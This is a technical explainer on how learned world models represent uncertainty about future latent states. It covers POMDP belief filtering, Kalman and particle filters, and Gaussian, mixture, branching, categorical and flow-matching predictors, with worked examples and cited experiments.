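# Uncertainty over Future Latent States in Learned World Models: Prediction, Filtering and Planning

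## Hidden states, beliefs and how a belief is updated

A world model is a learned model of how an environment changes, particularly when an agent acts. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to predict the outcomes of plans before carrying any of them out. The term is loose, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. Many of these systems make their predictions using a latent state, a compact learned vector or code that represents the current situation. The model uses the current latent state and an action to predict the next latent state, and often the reward the agent will receive.

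The next state is rarely certain, because sensors show only part of a scene, the world is partly random, and a model trained on limited data will be wrong in places. If the model outputs only one next state, the planner can't tell a reliable prediction from a guess. Many world models therefore output a probability distribution over next states, and the planner weighs the possible futures by their probabilities. Control engineers and operations researchers worked out most of the mathematics in the 1960s and 1970s for systems whose rules they already knew, where it is easier to follow because nothing has to be learned.

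### The agent that sees only part of its world

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with a robot that has a map of a large office building. When it drives from one hallway intersection to the next, it sometimes overshoots or stays where it was, and its sensors sometimes register a T-junction as an L-junction. Many corners also look alike, so the robot can't work out where it is from a single reading and has to combine its past actions and observations.

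A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) formalizes this problem. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations. A transition model $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. An observation model $p(o \mid s', a)$ gives the probability that the agent then receives observation $o$, and a function $R(s,a)$ gives the expected reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximize expected total reward, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It knows all these rules but not the current state $s$. If it could see $s$ at every step, the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) compares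 an MDP to a frog jumping between lily pads. In a POMDP, fog covers the pond, so the frog is no longer certain which pad it is on.

The hidden state $s$ is the real situation of the world. The latent state of a learned model is an internal code, and Zhu assumes no one-to-one match between the two.

An agent that cannot observe its state directly could keep a single best guess, or point estimate, such as the most probable state or the average of the possible states. Suppose the office robot is almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, and the two are about equally likely. The average is then about five and a half, which does not correspond to any floor. The most probable floor might be right only slightly more than half the time, and a robot that stores only that guess has no record of its uncertainty, so it has no reason to stop and read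 a sign on the wall. An agent can instead keep a probability for every state. This distribution over the current hidden state, given all past observations and actions, is called the belief.

### Predict, then update

The agent could work out its belief from the entire history at every step, but the history keeps getting longer. The Bayes filter avoids this. It computes the new belief from the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation, in two steps. The predict step pushes the old belief $b$ through the transition model:

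$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} p(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

For each possible next state $s'$, the sum adds up all the ways of getting there: the probability that the world was in $s$, times the probability of a move from $s$ to $s'$. With continuous states an integral replaces the sum. The result $\bar b$ is the prior, the distribution over the current state before the agent takes the current observation into account. The update step then brings the observation in:

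$$b'(s') = \frac{p(o \mid s', a)\, \bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} p(o \mid s'', a)\, \bar b(s'')}$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each state by the likelihood, which is the probability that this state would have produced the observation. Dividing each product by the sum of the products makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the posterior, which is the agent's belief until it next acts. The sum of the products is also the probability that the model gave to the observation before it arrived. If it is repeatedly very small, the model is a bad model of its surroundings.

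Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the filter with a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival. The other squares look identical. The action EAST moves the agent one square east with probability 0.9 and one square west with probability 0.1, and an agent that runs into an end wall stays where it is. The agent starts in one of the three plain squares, with probability 1/3 for each, and moves east. The predict step gives the belief (0.067, 0.300, 0.333, 0.300). The agent then does not see the goal, an observation with probability 0 in the third square and 1 everywhere else. The update step therefore removes the 0.333 and divides the rest by 0.667, which leaves (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After another move east, again with no goal in sight, the belief is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). Most of the probability is now on the easternmost square, although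 the agent has observed only that it is not at the goal.

### The tiger problem

The same paper contains the field's standard toy example. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. The reward is +10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the problem resets and the tiger is placed behind a random door.

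Listening does not move the tiger, so the predict step changes nothing and the update step does all the work. Start with probability 0.50 that the tiger is on the left. The agent listens and hears it on the left:

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.50}{0.85 \times 0.50 + 0.15 \times 0.50} = 0.85$$

It listens again and hears the same:

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.85}{0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.7225}{0.745} \approx 0.97$$

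If the second sound had come from the right, the belief would have gone back to 0.50. A sound from the left multiplies the odds on the left by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and a sound from the right divides them by the same number. The belief therefore depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other, not on their order.

If the agent believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, the expected payoff of opening the right-hand door is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. At 0.97 it is about +6.7. The most probable state is "tiger on the left" in both cases, so an agent that kept only that state could not tell the bad bet from the good one. The best long-run policy that Kaelbling and colleagues compute is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. When they cut the reliability of listening from 85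 to 65 per cent, the required lead rises to five. That lead brings the belief to about 0.96, close to the 0.97 that a lead of two gives at the higher reliability.

### Two forms a computer can handle

A table of probabilities works for four squares, but a robot arm has continuous positions and speeds. For most such systems, the integral in the predict step has no closed form. The Kalman filter computes the belief exactly for one special class of systems, and the particle filter approximates it for nearly any system.

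Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, gave the first of these its name. It applies when the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise, $s' = As + Ba + w$, and the observation is a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise, $o = Cs + v$. As Zhu notes, a belief that starts out Gaussian in such a system stays Gaussian for good, so the filter has to store only a mean $m$ and a covariance $P$. Write $W$ and $V$ for the covariances of the two noises. The predict step is

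$$\bar m = Am + Ba, \qquad \bar P = APA^\top + W$$

and the update step is

$$K = \bar P C^\top (C \bar P C^\top + V)^{-1}, \qquad m' = \bar m + K(o - C\bar m), \qquad P' = (I - KC)\bar P.$$

The matrix $K$ is the Kalman gain. It sets how far the mean moves towards the new reading.

In a one-dimensional example, nobody pushes the object, so there is no action, and $A = C = 1$. The belief about its position is $N(0, 3)$, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 3, and the process noise, the random drift in each step, has variance 1. The predict step keeps the mean at 0 and adds the variances, giving $N(0, 4)$. A sensor whose noise has variance 1 then reads 2. The gain is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the mean moves 80 per cent of the way from 0 to the reading, reaching 1.6, and the variance falls to (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8. Over many steps, the variance settles near 0.62 if there is a reading at every step and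 grows by 1 per step if there are none.

The formula for the variance does not include the reading. If the sensor had read 20, the mean would have moved to 16 and the variance would still have been 0.8, even though 20 is about nine standard deviations from the reading the model predicted. A Kalman filter's stated uncertainty depends on its assumptions about noise, and a surprising observation does not change it.

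A particle filter can represent beliefs that a single Gaussian cannot, such as the belief that a robot is on either the fourth floor or the seventh. It uses a set of sample states, called particles, and the share of particles in a region is the probability of that region. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (Tan and Xu, 2026) uses the basic version, which repeats three operations at every time step. It first propagates the particles by drawing a random next state for each one from the transition model. It then reweights each particle in proportion to the likelihood of the new observation in that particle's state. Finally, it resamples by drawing the same number of particles from the weighted set, with chances proportional to the weights, so that likely particles are copied several times and unlikely ones disappear.

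The corridor example shows that particle filtering is the Bayes filter done by sampling. If we start with 300 particles in the plain squares, 100 in each, and move them east, on average 20 end up in the first square, 90 in the second, 100 in the goal and 90 in the last. The agent does not see the goal, so the 100 particles there get weight zero. Resampling 300 from the remaining 200 gives about 30, 135, 0 and 135, matching the proportions 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450 from the exact calculation.

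Individual runs vary around these averages, and the variation shrinks as the number of particles grows. A worse problem with using few particles is that they can miss rare states entirely. If a state has a probability of one in a thousand, a set of 300 particles will probably include none in that state, and reweighting cannot correct this because it only changes the weights of existing particles.

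### Why the belief is enough

An agent can discard the history and keep only the belief without losing expected reward, as Mahajan's course notes on POMDPs prove in the chapter *Introduction*. The expected immediate reward of an action is $\sum_s b(s) R(s,a)$, which depends on the history only through the belief. The belief and the action also determine the probability of each possible next observation, which is the divisor in the update step, and the Bayes filter then gives the next belief. The result follows by reasoning backwards from the last decision. Only the immediate reward counts there, so two histories with the same belief have the same best action and the same value. One decision earlier, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the last decision, and both depend on the history only through the belief. The same reasoning applies to every earlier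 decision.

The notes also prove that the belief does not depend on the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions. The probability of a history contains one factor for each choice the agent made, but these factors appear in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule, so they cancel. The proof requires the agent to remember its actions. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, point out that an observer who sees only the observations would also need to know the policy.

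An information state is any summary of the history that lets an agent act as well as it could with the full history. The full history is trivially one, and the belief is another. In the tiger problem, how many more times the tiger has been heard on one side than the other is also an information state, because it determines the belief. Some learned models use a network's summary of the past instead of a belief, and that summary may or may not be an information state.

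A point estimate is enough when the system is linear, the noise Gaussian and the cost quadratic. The best controller then computes the mean of the belief and acts as if it were the true state. Zhu describes this result, known as the certainty-equivalence principle. It holds because the expected quadratic cost is the cost at the mean plus a term that depends only on the covariance, and in a Kalman filter no action can change the covariance. Neither condition holds in the tiger problem, where the penalties are lopsided and listening narrows the belief.

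Several people reached these results at about the same time. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, treated the control problem for finite horizons. Monahan credits Charlotte Striebel with proving that the belief is sufficient for a wide class of control problems. Kaelbling and colleagues later brought the theory into artificial intelligence.

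Since the belief is all the agent needs, a planner can treat the belief itself as the state. The result is the belief MDP. Its states are probability distributions, its actions are the original actions, and the agent always knows which state it is in, because it knows its own belief. Write $\tau(b,a,o)$ for the output of the Bayes filter. The best achievable value $V$ then satisfies

$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s) R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o p(o \mid b, a)\, V(\tau(b,a,o)) \Big].$$

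In the tiger problem, an agent with belief 0.85 about the tiger's location that listens will move to 0.97 with probability 0.745 and back to 0.50 with probability 0.255. The probability-weighted average of these two beliefs is still 0.85. In general, an agent cannot expect an observation it has not yet made to change its belief on average.

However, there are infinitely many possible beliefs, even with two doors. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, showed that with finitely many decisions left, the optimal value is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the belief. This structure makes exact solutions possible for small problems. Consider the tiger problem with one decision left, and let $p$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left. The expected reward is $110p - 100$ for opening the right door, $10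 - 110p$ for opening the left door, and $-1$ for listening. The optimal value is the highest of the three. Listening is best between $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$, so the graph is a trough with a flat bottom. Uncertain beliefs lie at the bottom, and the value rises if the belief moves far enough towards either end.

### Belief propagation, filtering and smoothing

Papers on world models use "belief propagation" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a planner pushes a belief forward through the transition model by repeating the predict step, with no updates because no observations have arrived yet.

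The wider meaning comes from probabilistic graphical models, where nodes stand for uncertain quantities and edges join those that bear directly on each other. Belief propagation is then an algorithm in which each node sends its neighbours a message, a table of numbers that sums up the evidence on its own side of the graph. A POMDP's history, once the actions are in the past, is a very simple graph of this sort. The states form a chain $s_1, s_2, s_3, \ldots$, and each state has its observation hanging off it. The message that travels forward along the chain is

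$$\alpha_t(s_t) = p(o_t \mid s_t, a_{t-1}) \sum_{s_{t-1}} p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\, \alpha_{t-1}(s_{t-1}).$$

The sum is the predict step, and multiplying it by the factor in front is the update step without the normalization. Dividing $\alpha_t$ by its sum over states gives the belief. Filtering is message passing in one direction along a chain.

Filtering estimates the current state from past and present observations. Smoothing also uses later observations, through messages passed backwards in time. Särkkä and Svensson's textbook *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* (2023) covers both. In the corridor, the filtered belief after the first move east was (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). The agent then made a second move and still did not find the goal. The probability of missing the goal on that move was 1 for an agent in the first square, 0.1 for one in the second and 0.9 for one in the last.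 These probabilities form the backward message. Multiplying the filtered belief by them and rescaling gives the smoothed distribution for the moment after the first move, (0.182, 0.082, 0, 0.736), in which the second square's probability has fallen from 0.450 to 0.082.

An agent that has to act now can only filter, since later observations do not exist yet. Smoothing is for recorded data, including the recordings used to train world models.

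### Uncertainty about the state, about chance and about the model

A belief represents the agent's uncertainty about the present state, which it can reduce by observing again. This is easily confused with two other kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and no amount of data removes it. However long the agent listens before it opens a door, it cannot learn where the tiger will go after the reset. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of data or knowledge. An agent that is unsure whether its hearing is right 85 or 65 per cent of the time has this kind, and it could resolve it by collecting more examples.

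In the Kalman example, the predicted variance of 4 was the sum of 3 for the unknown present position and 1 for future drift. Neither term accounts for the possibility that the drift is larger than the model assumes. This omission is deliberate in the classical theory. Monahan observes that in a POMDP the decision maker knows every element of the process except the current state, and he assigns problems with unknown transition probabilities to a separate literature on Bayesian control.

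A wrong starting belief does less harm than a wrong model, because later observations can often correct it. Kara and Yüksel review conditions under which this happens. One is that the states mix enough that, for every action, the next-state distributions from any two starting states overlap by more than half. The expected gap between a filter that started wrong and one that started right then shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step, however poor the sensor is. Another is that the observations are informative enough to tell the states apart, as the sounds in the tiger problem are. Both require the starting belief to give some probability to every possible state. An agent that begins certain that the tiger is on the left will stay certain whatever it hears, because the update multiplies the zero probability of "right" by the likelihood and gets zero.

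A more accurate filter cannot correct a wrong model. The reward in a belief MDP can look odd, because the agent seems to earn it merely for believing that it is in a good state. Kaelbling and colleagues answer that the belief comes from a correct model of the world, so its probabilities are the true ones. A learned model may not be correct. Suppose the agent hears correctly 65 per cent of the time, but the figure in its model is 85 per cent. After two sounds from the left, the filter correctly applies this model and gives a probability of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left, so opening the right-hand door appears to have an expected reward of +6.7. The true probability is about 0.78, and the true expected reward is −14.7.

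Tan and Xu separate the two errors in their analysis of an agent that learns its model as it acts. The agent fits the model to all its past data, freezes it for a period, filters with it as though it were correct, and then refits it. Their bound on the reward this agent loses has one term for filter error, which shrinks with more particles, and another for model error, which shrinks only with more data.

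An agent can also treat an unknown part of its model as part of the hidden state. In the tiger problem, the state would become a pair, the tiger's side and the reliability of the agent's hearing, and the Bayes filter would update both at once. Zhu notes that when an agent does not know which environment it is in, its history stays useful even if it sees the physical state perfectly, because past transitions help to identify the environment's rules. With two doors and two possible levels of hearing, the belief is a table of four probabilities, but an exact belief over the millions of weights in a neural network is infeasible to compute.

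## How a network represents a distribution over the next latent state

Classical filtering starts with a known transition model. A world model has to learn one from recordings, which show only the one next state that followed each situation. The model is a neural network that outputs a fixed-length list of numbers. Its designer chooses what kind of distribution those numbers describe and the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

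### The average of the possible futures

The simplest network outputs one vector $\hat z$. Training minimizes its squared distance from $z$, the latent state that an encoder network computes from the next observation. Write $m$ for the average next latent state in a given situation, over everything that could happen there. The expected loss then splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat z - z\|^2 = \|\hat z - m\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|z - m\|^2$$

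The network's output affects only the first term, which is zero when $\hat z = m$. Squared-error training therefore yields the conditional mean.

*MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a robot that may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Suppose the obstacle has radius 0.5 and is centred at position 0, the two routes are at −1 and +1, and the robot goes right 70 per cent of the time. The mean position is 0.4, which is inside the obstacle. Always predicting +1 gives an expected squared error of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, while predicting 0.4 gives 0.84. Training to minimise squared error therefore favours 0.4, a position the robot cannot occupy.

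A different loss would give a different point. Absolute error gives the median, which is +1 here, so the prediction leaves out the left-hand route. *Branch-JEPA* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that this limit lies in the predictor's output, so it remains even if the encoder has kept all the relevant information. In a learned latent space, the average can be even stranger, because the midpoint between two codes may not be the code of any scene.

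Squared error also contains an assumption about uncertainty, as Huang showed in *VJEPA* (2026). The negative log-likelihood of $z$ under a Gaussian with mean $\hat z$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in all $d$ dimensions is

$$-\log \mathcal{N}(z;\, \hat z,\, \sigma^2 I) = \frac{\|z - \hat z\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

If $\sigma$ is fixed, the last term is constant and the first is proportional to squared error. A point predictor trained with squared error is therefore equivalent to a Gaussian predictor with the same spread in an empty corridor as at a busy crossing.

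### A Gaussian with a learned spread

The smallest change is to let the network output the spread as well. A diagonal Gaussian has a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each latent dimension, and the loss is its negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left[ \frac{(z_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i \right] + \text{constant}$$

Increasing $\sigma_i$ shrinks the first term, which penalizes errors, but raises the second. Their sum is smallest when $\sigma_i$ equals the typical size of the error in that situation. To draw a sample, the model multiplies standard Gaussian noise by $\sigma$ and adds $\mu$.

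"Diagonal" means that the dimensions vary independently. For a latent state of 192 numbers, a full covariance matrix has 18,528 separate entries and a diagonal one has 192. A diagonal matrix plus a low-rank one falls between the two and can represent a few strong correlations.

But a Gaussian has only one peak. If the robot goes left and right equally often, the best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 38 per cent of its samples land inside the obstacle, and its density is 1.65 times higher at the obstacle's centre than on either route. The standard deviation now represents the uncertainty, but a collision is still the most likely outcome under the model.

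Learning the spread also makes variance collapse possible. Where the network fits a training example almost exactly, it can lower the loss without limit by shrinking $\sigma$ towards zero, because $\log\sigma$ goes to minus infinity. In 192 dimensions, each halving of every $\sigma_i$ lowers the loss on that example by about 133, and the predicted spread becomes too small for new data. The usual remedy is to set a minimum $\sigma$. Huang computes $\sigma = \sigma_{\min} + \text{softplus}(s)$, where $s$ is the network's raw output and softplus is a smooth function that is always positive.

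### Gaussian mixtures

A mixture density network outputs several Gaussians with a weight for each. With $K$ components, the predictive distribution is

$$p(z' \mid z, a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(z';\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

where the weights $\pi_k$ add up to 1, and all the weights, means and covariances depend on the current latent state and the action. The idea is old. Huang traces it to Bishop's work of 1994 on problems with several right answers, and notes that Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) already predicted a mixture over future latents.

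The loss is the negative logarithm of this sum, evaluated at the next state that occurred. Because the logarithm is taken of the whole sum, one component close to the outcome is enough for a low loss, and the others can cover other futures. To sample a next state, the model picks a component according to the weights, then draws from that component's Gaussian. A model that picks a new component at every time step can jump from the left-hand route to the right-hand one partway through a sequence.

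A mixture also separates two sources of spread. Writing $\bar\mu$ for the weighted average of the means, the total covariance is

$$\sum_k \pi_k \Sigma_k + \sum_k \pi_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^\top$$

The first term is the variation around each candidate future, and the second is the variation between the candidates. A single Gaussian can match their total but cannot show how much each term contributes. Huang warns that neither term covers epistemic uncertainty.

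Mixtures suffer from variance collapse too, and more easily, since one component can shrink onto a few training targets while the others look after the rest. They can also lose components. How far a training example moves component $k$ depends on its responsibility, which is the probability, once the outcome is known, that component $k$ produced it:

$$r_k = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(z';\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(z';\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}$$

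Suppose a two-component Gaussian mixture starts training with one component close to the target and the other eight standard deviations away. The distant component has a responsibility of about $10^{-14}$, so it hardly moves, and its weight shrinks. If no example ever brings it back, the mixture becomes, in effect, a single Gaussian.

Huang's safeguard averages each component's responsibility over a batch of examples and adds a penalty, $\sum_k [\rho_{\min} - \bar r_k]_+^2$, for components whose average $\bar r_k$ falls below a small threshold $\rho_{\min}$. Because the penalty depends on the average over many situations, the model can still put nearly all its weight on one component when the future is clear. A common diagnostic is the effective number of components, the exponential of the entropy of the weights. Weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) give about 1.1, and weights of (0.48, 0.46, 0.06)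 give about 2.4. This number is not a reliable count of distinct futures, since two components may predict the same one.

### An experiment with a known answer

Real recordings never show the full distribution of possible outcomes, so Huang's first experiment uses an artificial world where that distribution is known exactly. The latent state has two dimensions, and there is no encoder to train. Each example starts from a random point $(X_1, X_2)$ in a square. A hidden coin flip selects one of two branches, with probability $\text{sigmoid}(1.8X_1 - 0.7X_2)$ of going right. The next state is drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.12 around that branch's centre, and the two centres are 2.5 apart. The predictor receives the starting point but not the result of the coin flip.

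Huang trained a point predictor, a Gaussian and a two-part mixture on 6,000 examples and tested them on 2,000 others, repeating everything with five random seeds. The Gaussian network had 10,597 parameters and the mixture 10,570, so size cannot explain a difference between them. The main measure was the energy distance between the predicted distribution $Q$ and the true one $P$:

$$\mathcal{E}(P,Q) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|X - Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X - X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y - Y'\|$$

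Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $Q$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from $P$. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

The energy distance to the true distribution was 0.8685 for the point predictor, 0.1913 for the Gaussian and 0.0022 for the mixture. The mixture's negative log-likelihood was −0.793, close to the true distribution's −0.816, while the Gaussian's was 0.826. The mixture's branch probabilities were within about 0.01 of the true values on average. Both of its components stayed in use, although Huang had switched off the dead-component penalty.

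Huang then moved the branches closer together, leaving the noise unchanged.

| Distance between branch centres | Energy distance, Gaussian | Energy distance, two-part mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 |
| 0.2 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 |
| 0.5 | 0.0069 | 0.0011 |
| 1.0 | 0.0391 | 0.0010 |
| 2.0 | 0.1379 | 0.0012 |
| 2.5 | 0.1913 | 0.0022 |

In the first two rows the Gaussian does as well as the mixture, and the differences are within the variation between seeds. This is expected, because two equally likely Gaussians of the same width have two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations (0.24 here) apart, and below that the future has one peak. Raising the standard deviation within each branch from 0.12 to 0.80 had a similar effect, reducing the Gaussian's energy distance to 0.0144, against 0.0034 for the mixture.

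The experiment favors the mixture because the true distribution was a mixture of two Gaussians in two dimensions, and the network had exactly two components. It shows that training can recover the true distribution when the model family contains it, and that a network predicting a single Gaussian cannot, however many parameters the network has. It does not test how well a mixture handles hundreds of dimensions and an unknown number of futures.

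### A finite set of branches

Song and colleagues drop the Gaussians and keep only their centres. Their network outputs $K$ latent vectors $u_k$, each a complete candidate future, and a weight $\pi_k$ for each. Sampling means picking one vector according to the weights, though with six candidates a planner can consider them all. The network can't be trained by maximum likelihood, because a set of points gives zero density to any outcome that doesn't exactly match one of them.

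One way to train such a network is hard assignment, which moves only the branch closest to the actual outcome towards it and trains the weights to predict which branch will be closest. This encourages the branches to specialize, but a branch that is never closest receives no training.

The other way is to score the whole set with the energy score:

$$\text{ES} = \sum_k \pi_k \|u_k - z\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k,l} \pi_k \pi_l \|u_k - u_l\|$$

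The first term penalizes probability placed far from the outcome, and the second lowers the score when the branches are spread out. For the robot that goes left or right equally often, a single prediction of 0 scores 1. Two identical branches at 0 also score 1, since duplicates add no spread. Two branches at −1 and +1 score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and moving them out to −2 and +2 raises the score to 1 again. The expected energy score equals half the energy distance to the true distribution plus a constant that does not depend on the model, so minimizing it over single recorded outcomes moves the set of branches towards the whole distribution.

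Song and colleagues tested both methods on Argoverse 2, a dataset of recorded traffic, where the model is given five seconds of motion and predicts the next six. With six branches, the energy score on trajectories was 2.077 after training with the energy score and 2.220 after hard assignment. A single-output network of matched size scored 2.843. A predictor with one latent future and a decoder that turned it into six trajectories scored 2.114. About 95 per cent of the gain over the single output therefore came from producing six trajectories, and the rest from branching in the latent state rather than in the decoder. Latent branching still matters to a planner that works entirely in latent space, because it never runs the decoder.

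A Gaussian mixture did much worse in the same tests, scoring 2.383 after a search over twelve configurations. But Song and colleagues scored only its six means and their weights and ignored the spread around each mean, which is the mixture's one advantage over a set of points. Huang's comparison counted that spread, in a simulated navigation task with Gaussian noise around each of two routes. The mixture's energy distance was 0.0026, compared with 0.0212 for a simplified version of the branching predictor (lower is better). Both models predicted the two routes, so the gap comes from the spread around them. Which family scores better depends largely on whether the test counts local spread.

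Extra branches can help a model find more routes, but they can also add moves that do not exist. Song and colleagues built graphs from predicted next states on maze tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for goal-reaching agents, and checked them on recorded data. In a maze with teleporters, the graph contained a verified route in 19.2 per cent of cases with branches, 3.9 per cent with a mixture and 3.5 per cent with a single output. Across the mazes, 49 to 56 per cent of the branching model's predicted transitions were correct, compared with 62 to 90 per cent for the single output. No agent acted on the predictions.

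### Grids of categorical codes

A latent state can also be discrete, for example 32 variables with 32 possible values each. The network then outputs a 32 × 32 table of probabilities, with one row per variable, and a sample is one draw from each row. The loss is the cross-entropy, the sum over the variables of $-\log$ of the probability given to the value that occurred. The 1,024 outputs define a distribution over $32^{32}$ possible states. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, agents that learn to act inside their own world models, use latents of this kind and train the predictor together with a filter.

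If "left" and "right" are two values of one variable, a network trained with cross-entropy learns how often each occurs and cannot predict a value halfway between them. However, drawing several variables independently loses the correlations between them. If one variable encodes the robot's position and another its heading, the future might be either "left, heading left" or "right, heading right" with equal probability. Each row of the table then assigns 50% to left and 50% to right, so half of the samples combine the position of one future with the heading of the other.

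Models that treat the latent state as a sequence of tokens avoid this by predicting each token from those already drawn, much as a language model generates text. They can represent any dependence between the variables, but each prediction takes many more steps. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) finds that token sequences capture fine detail but typically require large datasets and large models and have slow inference. A discrete code also has limited resolution, and the model predicts the same future for any two situations that share a code.

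### Diffusion and flow matching

The most flexible family never writes the distribution down. The network learns to turn random noise into a plausible next latent state, and each fresh draw of noise gives another sample. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe the version called flow matching, which they use for the world model of their agent Dreamer 4. Training takes a real latent state $x_1$ and pure Gaussian noise $x_0$ and mixes them in a random proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

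$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\, x_1, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|f(x_\tau, \tau) - (x_1 - x_0)\|^2$$

The network $f$ learns to predict the direction from noise to data. In a world model, it also receives the past and the actions. To sample, the model starts at pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step of size $d$ in the predicted direction, $x_{\tau + d} = x_\tau + f(x_\tau,\tau)\,d$, until $\tau$ reaches 1.

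The loss is squared error again, so the network still learns an average, but only over the futures compatible with its noisy input. As the noise falls, fewer futures remain compatible. For the robot with equally likely routes at −1 and +1, the input at $\tau = 0$ is pure noise, so the best estimate of the final position is 0. At $\tau = 0.5$, an input of 0.25 is somewhat more likely to have come from the right-hand route, and the best estimate is 0.46. At $\tau = 0.8$, the same input is almost certain to have come from the right, and the estimate is 1.00. Each sample settles on one route as the noise is removed, and different noise can lead to different routes.

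This also explains why the method is slow. A single step of size 1 from pure noise goes to $x_0 + (m - x_0) = m$, the conditional mean, which is also what the point predictor outputs. Ordinary diffusion models take 64 steps or more. Dreamer 4 needs four steps per frame because it uses a shortcut method, in which the network also receives the step size and learns to make one large step land where two half-sized steps would have landed. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) needs only one step because its network is trained on the average direction along the path.

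Hafner and colleagues also give less weight to high-noise examples, because the loss there "degenerates to predicting the dataset mean" and the network learns little from them. They have the network predict the clean latent state instead of the direction, because small errors in predicted directions built up over long videos.

The drawback of this flexibility is that a flow model does not output probabilities. A mixture can give a collision branch an explicit weight of 0.02, but with a flow model that probability has to be estimated from samples, and a set of 50 samples will include no collisions about 36 per cent of the time.

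### What current world models predict

Large world models now fall into two groups, the first of which generates samples. Dreamer 4, a model in this group, trains its policy on futures it generates, and was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft by learning only from recorded play. Hafner and colleagues place Genie 3, Google DeepMind's generator of interactive scenes, among the controllable video models built on architectures such as diffusion transformers. In the 2026 version of their survey, Li and colleagues also list the robot models DreamZero and Cosmos Policy under video diffusion.

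The second group of models predicts a single point. Most are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the representation of the next observation without reconstructing its pixels. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) presents V-JEPA 2-AC, an action-conditioned model that predicts future representations one step at a time on top of a frozen video encoder. Training compares its predictions with the encoded video, both one step ahead and after the model has taken its own output as input. *RoboJEPA* (2026) scales up this approach on a large mixture of robot demonstrations. *ActField* (November 2026) still describes the standard design as a function from the current representation and action to one next representation.

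LeWorldModel (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains with plain squared error and a regularizer that pushes the latent states, taken over the whole dataset, towards a Gaussian distribution. The regularizer stops the encoder from mapping every observation to the same code, which would make prediction trivial. The Gaussian describes the set of all latent states, so it doesn't measure how uncertain any one prediction is. TD-MPC2, an agent outside the JEPA family that learns from rewards, also trains its predictor to match the encoding of the next observation, according to *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for comparing world models.

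Whether a model samples possible futures or predicts a single point depends roughly on its use. A model that generates video, or experience for training a policy, needs to produce concrete scenes, and an average of two scenes is useless for that. The JEPA planners score a candidate plan by the distance between its predicted end point and the code of a goal image, so a point prediction is enough. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) combines the two approaches in one robot controller. It regresses the future latents in a single pass and uses flow matching for the robot's actions, so it can represent several ways to act but only one future.

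### The case for a single prediction

Point prediction may be enough if the encoder leaves out what is hard to predict. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) states the hypothesis behind JEPAs, that the future is easier to predict in a learned representation than in the original observations. Much of what is unpredictable in a video, such as the flicker of leaves, does not matter to a robot. An encoder trained together with the predictor can lower the loss by omitting such details, and what remains may be close to deterministic. Huang's sweep supports part of this argument, since extra components add nothing when the possible futures nearly coincide.

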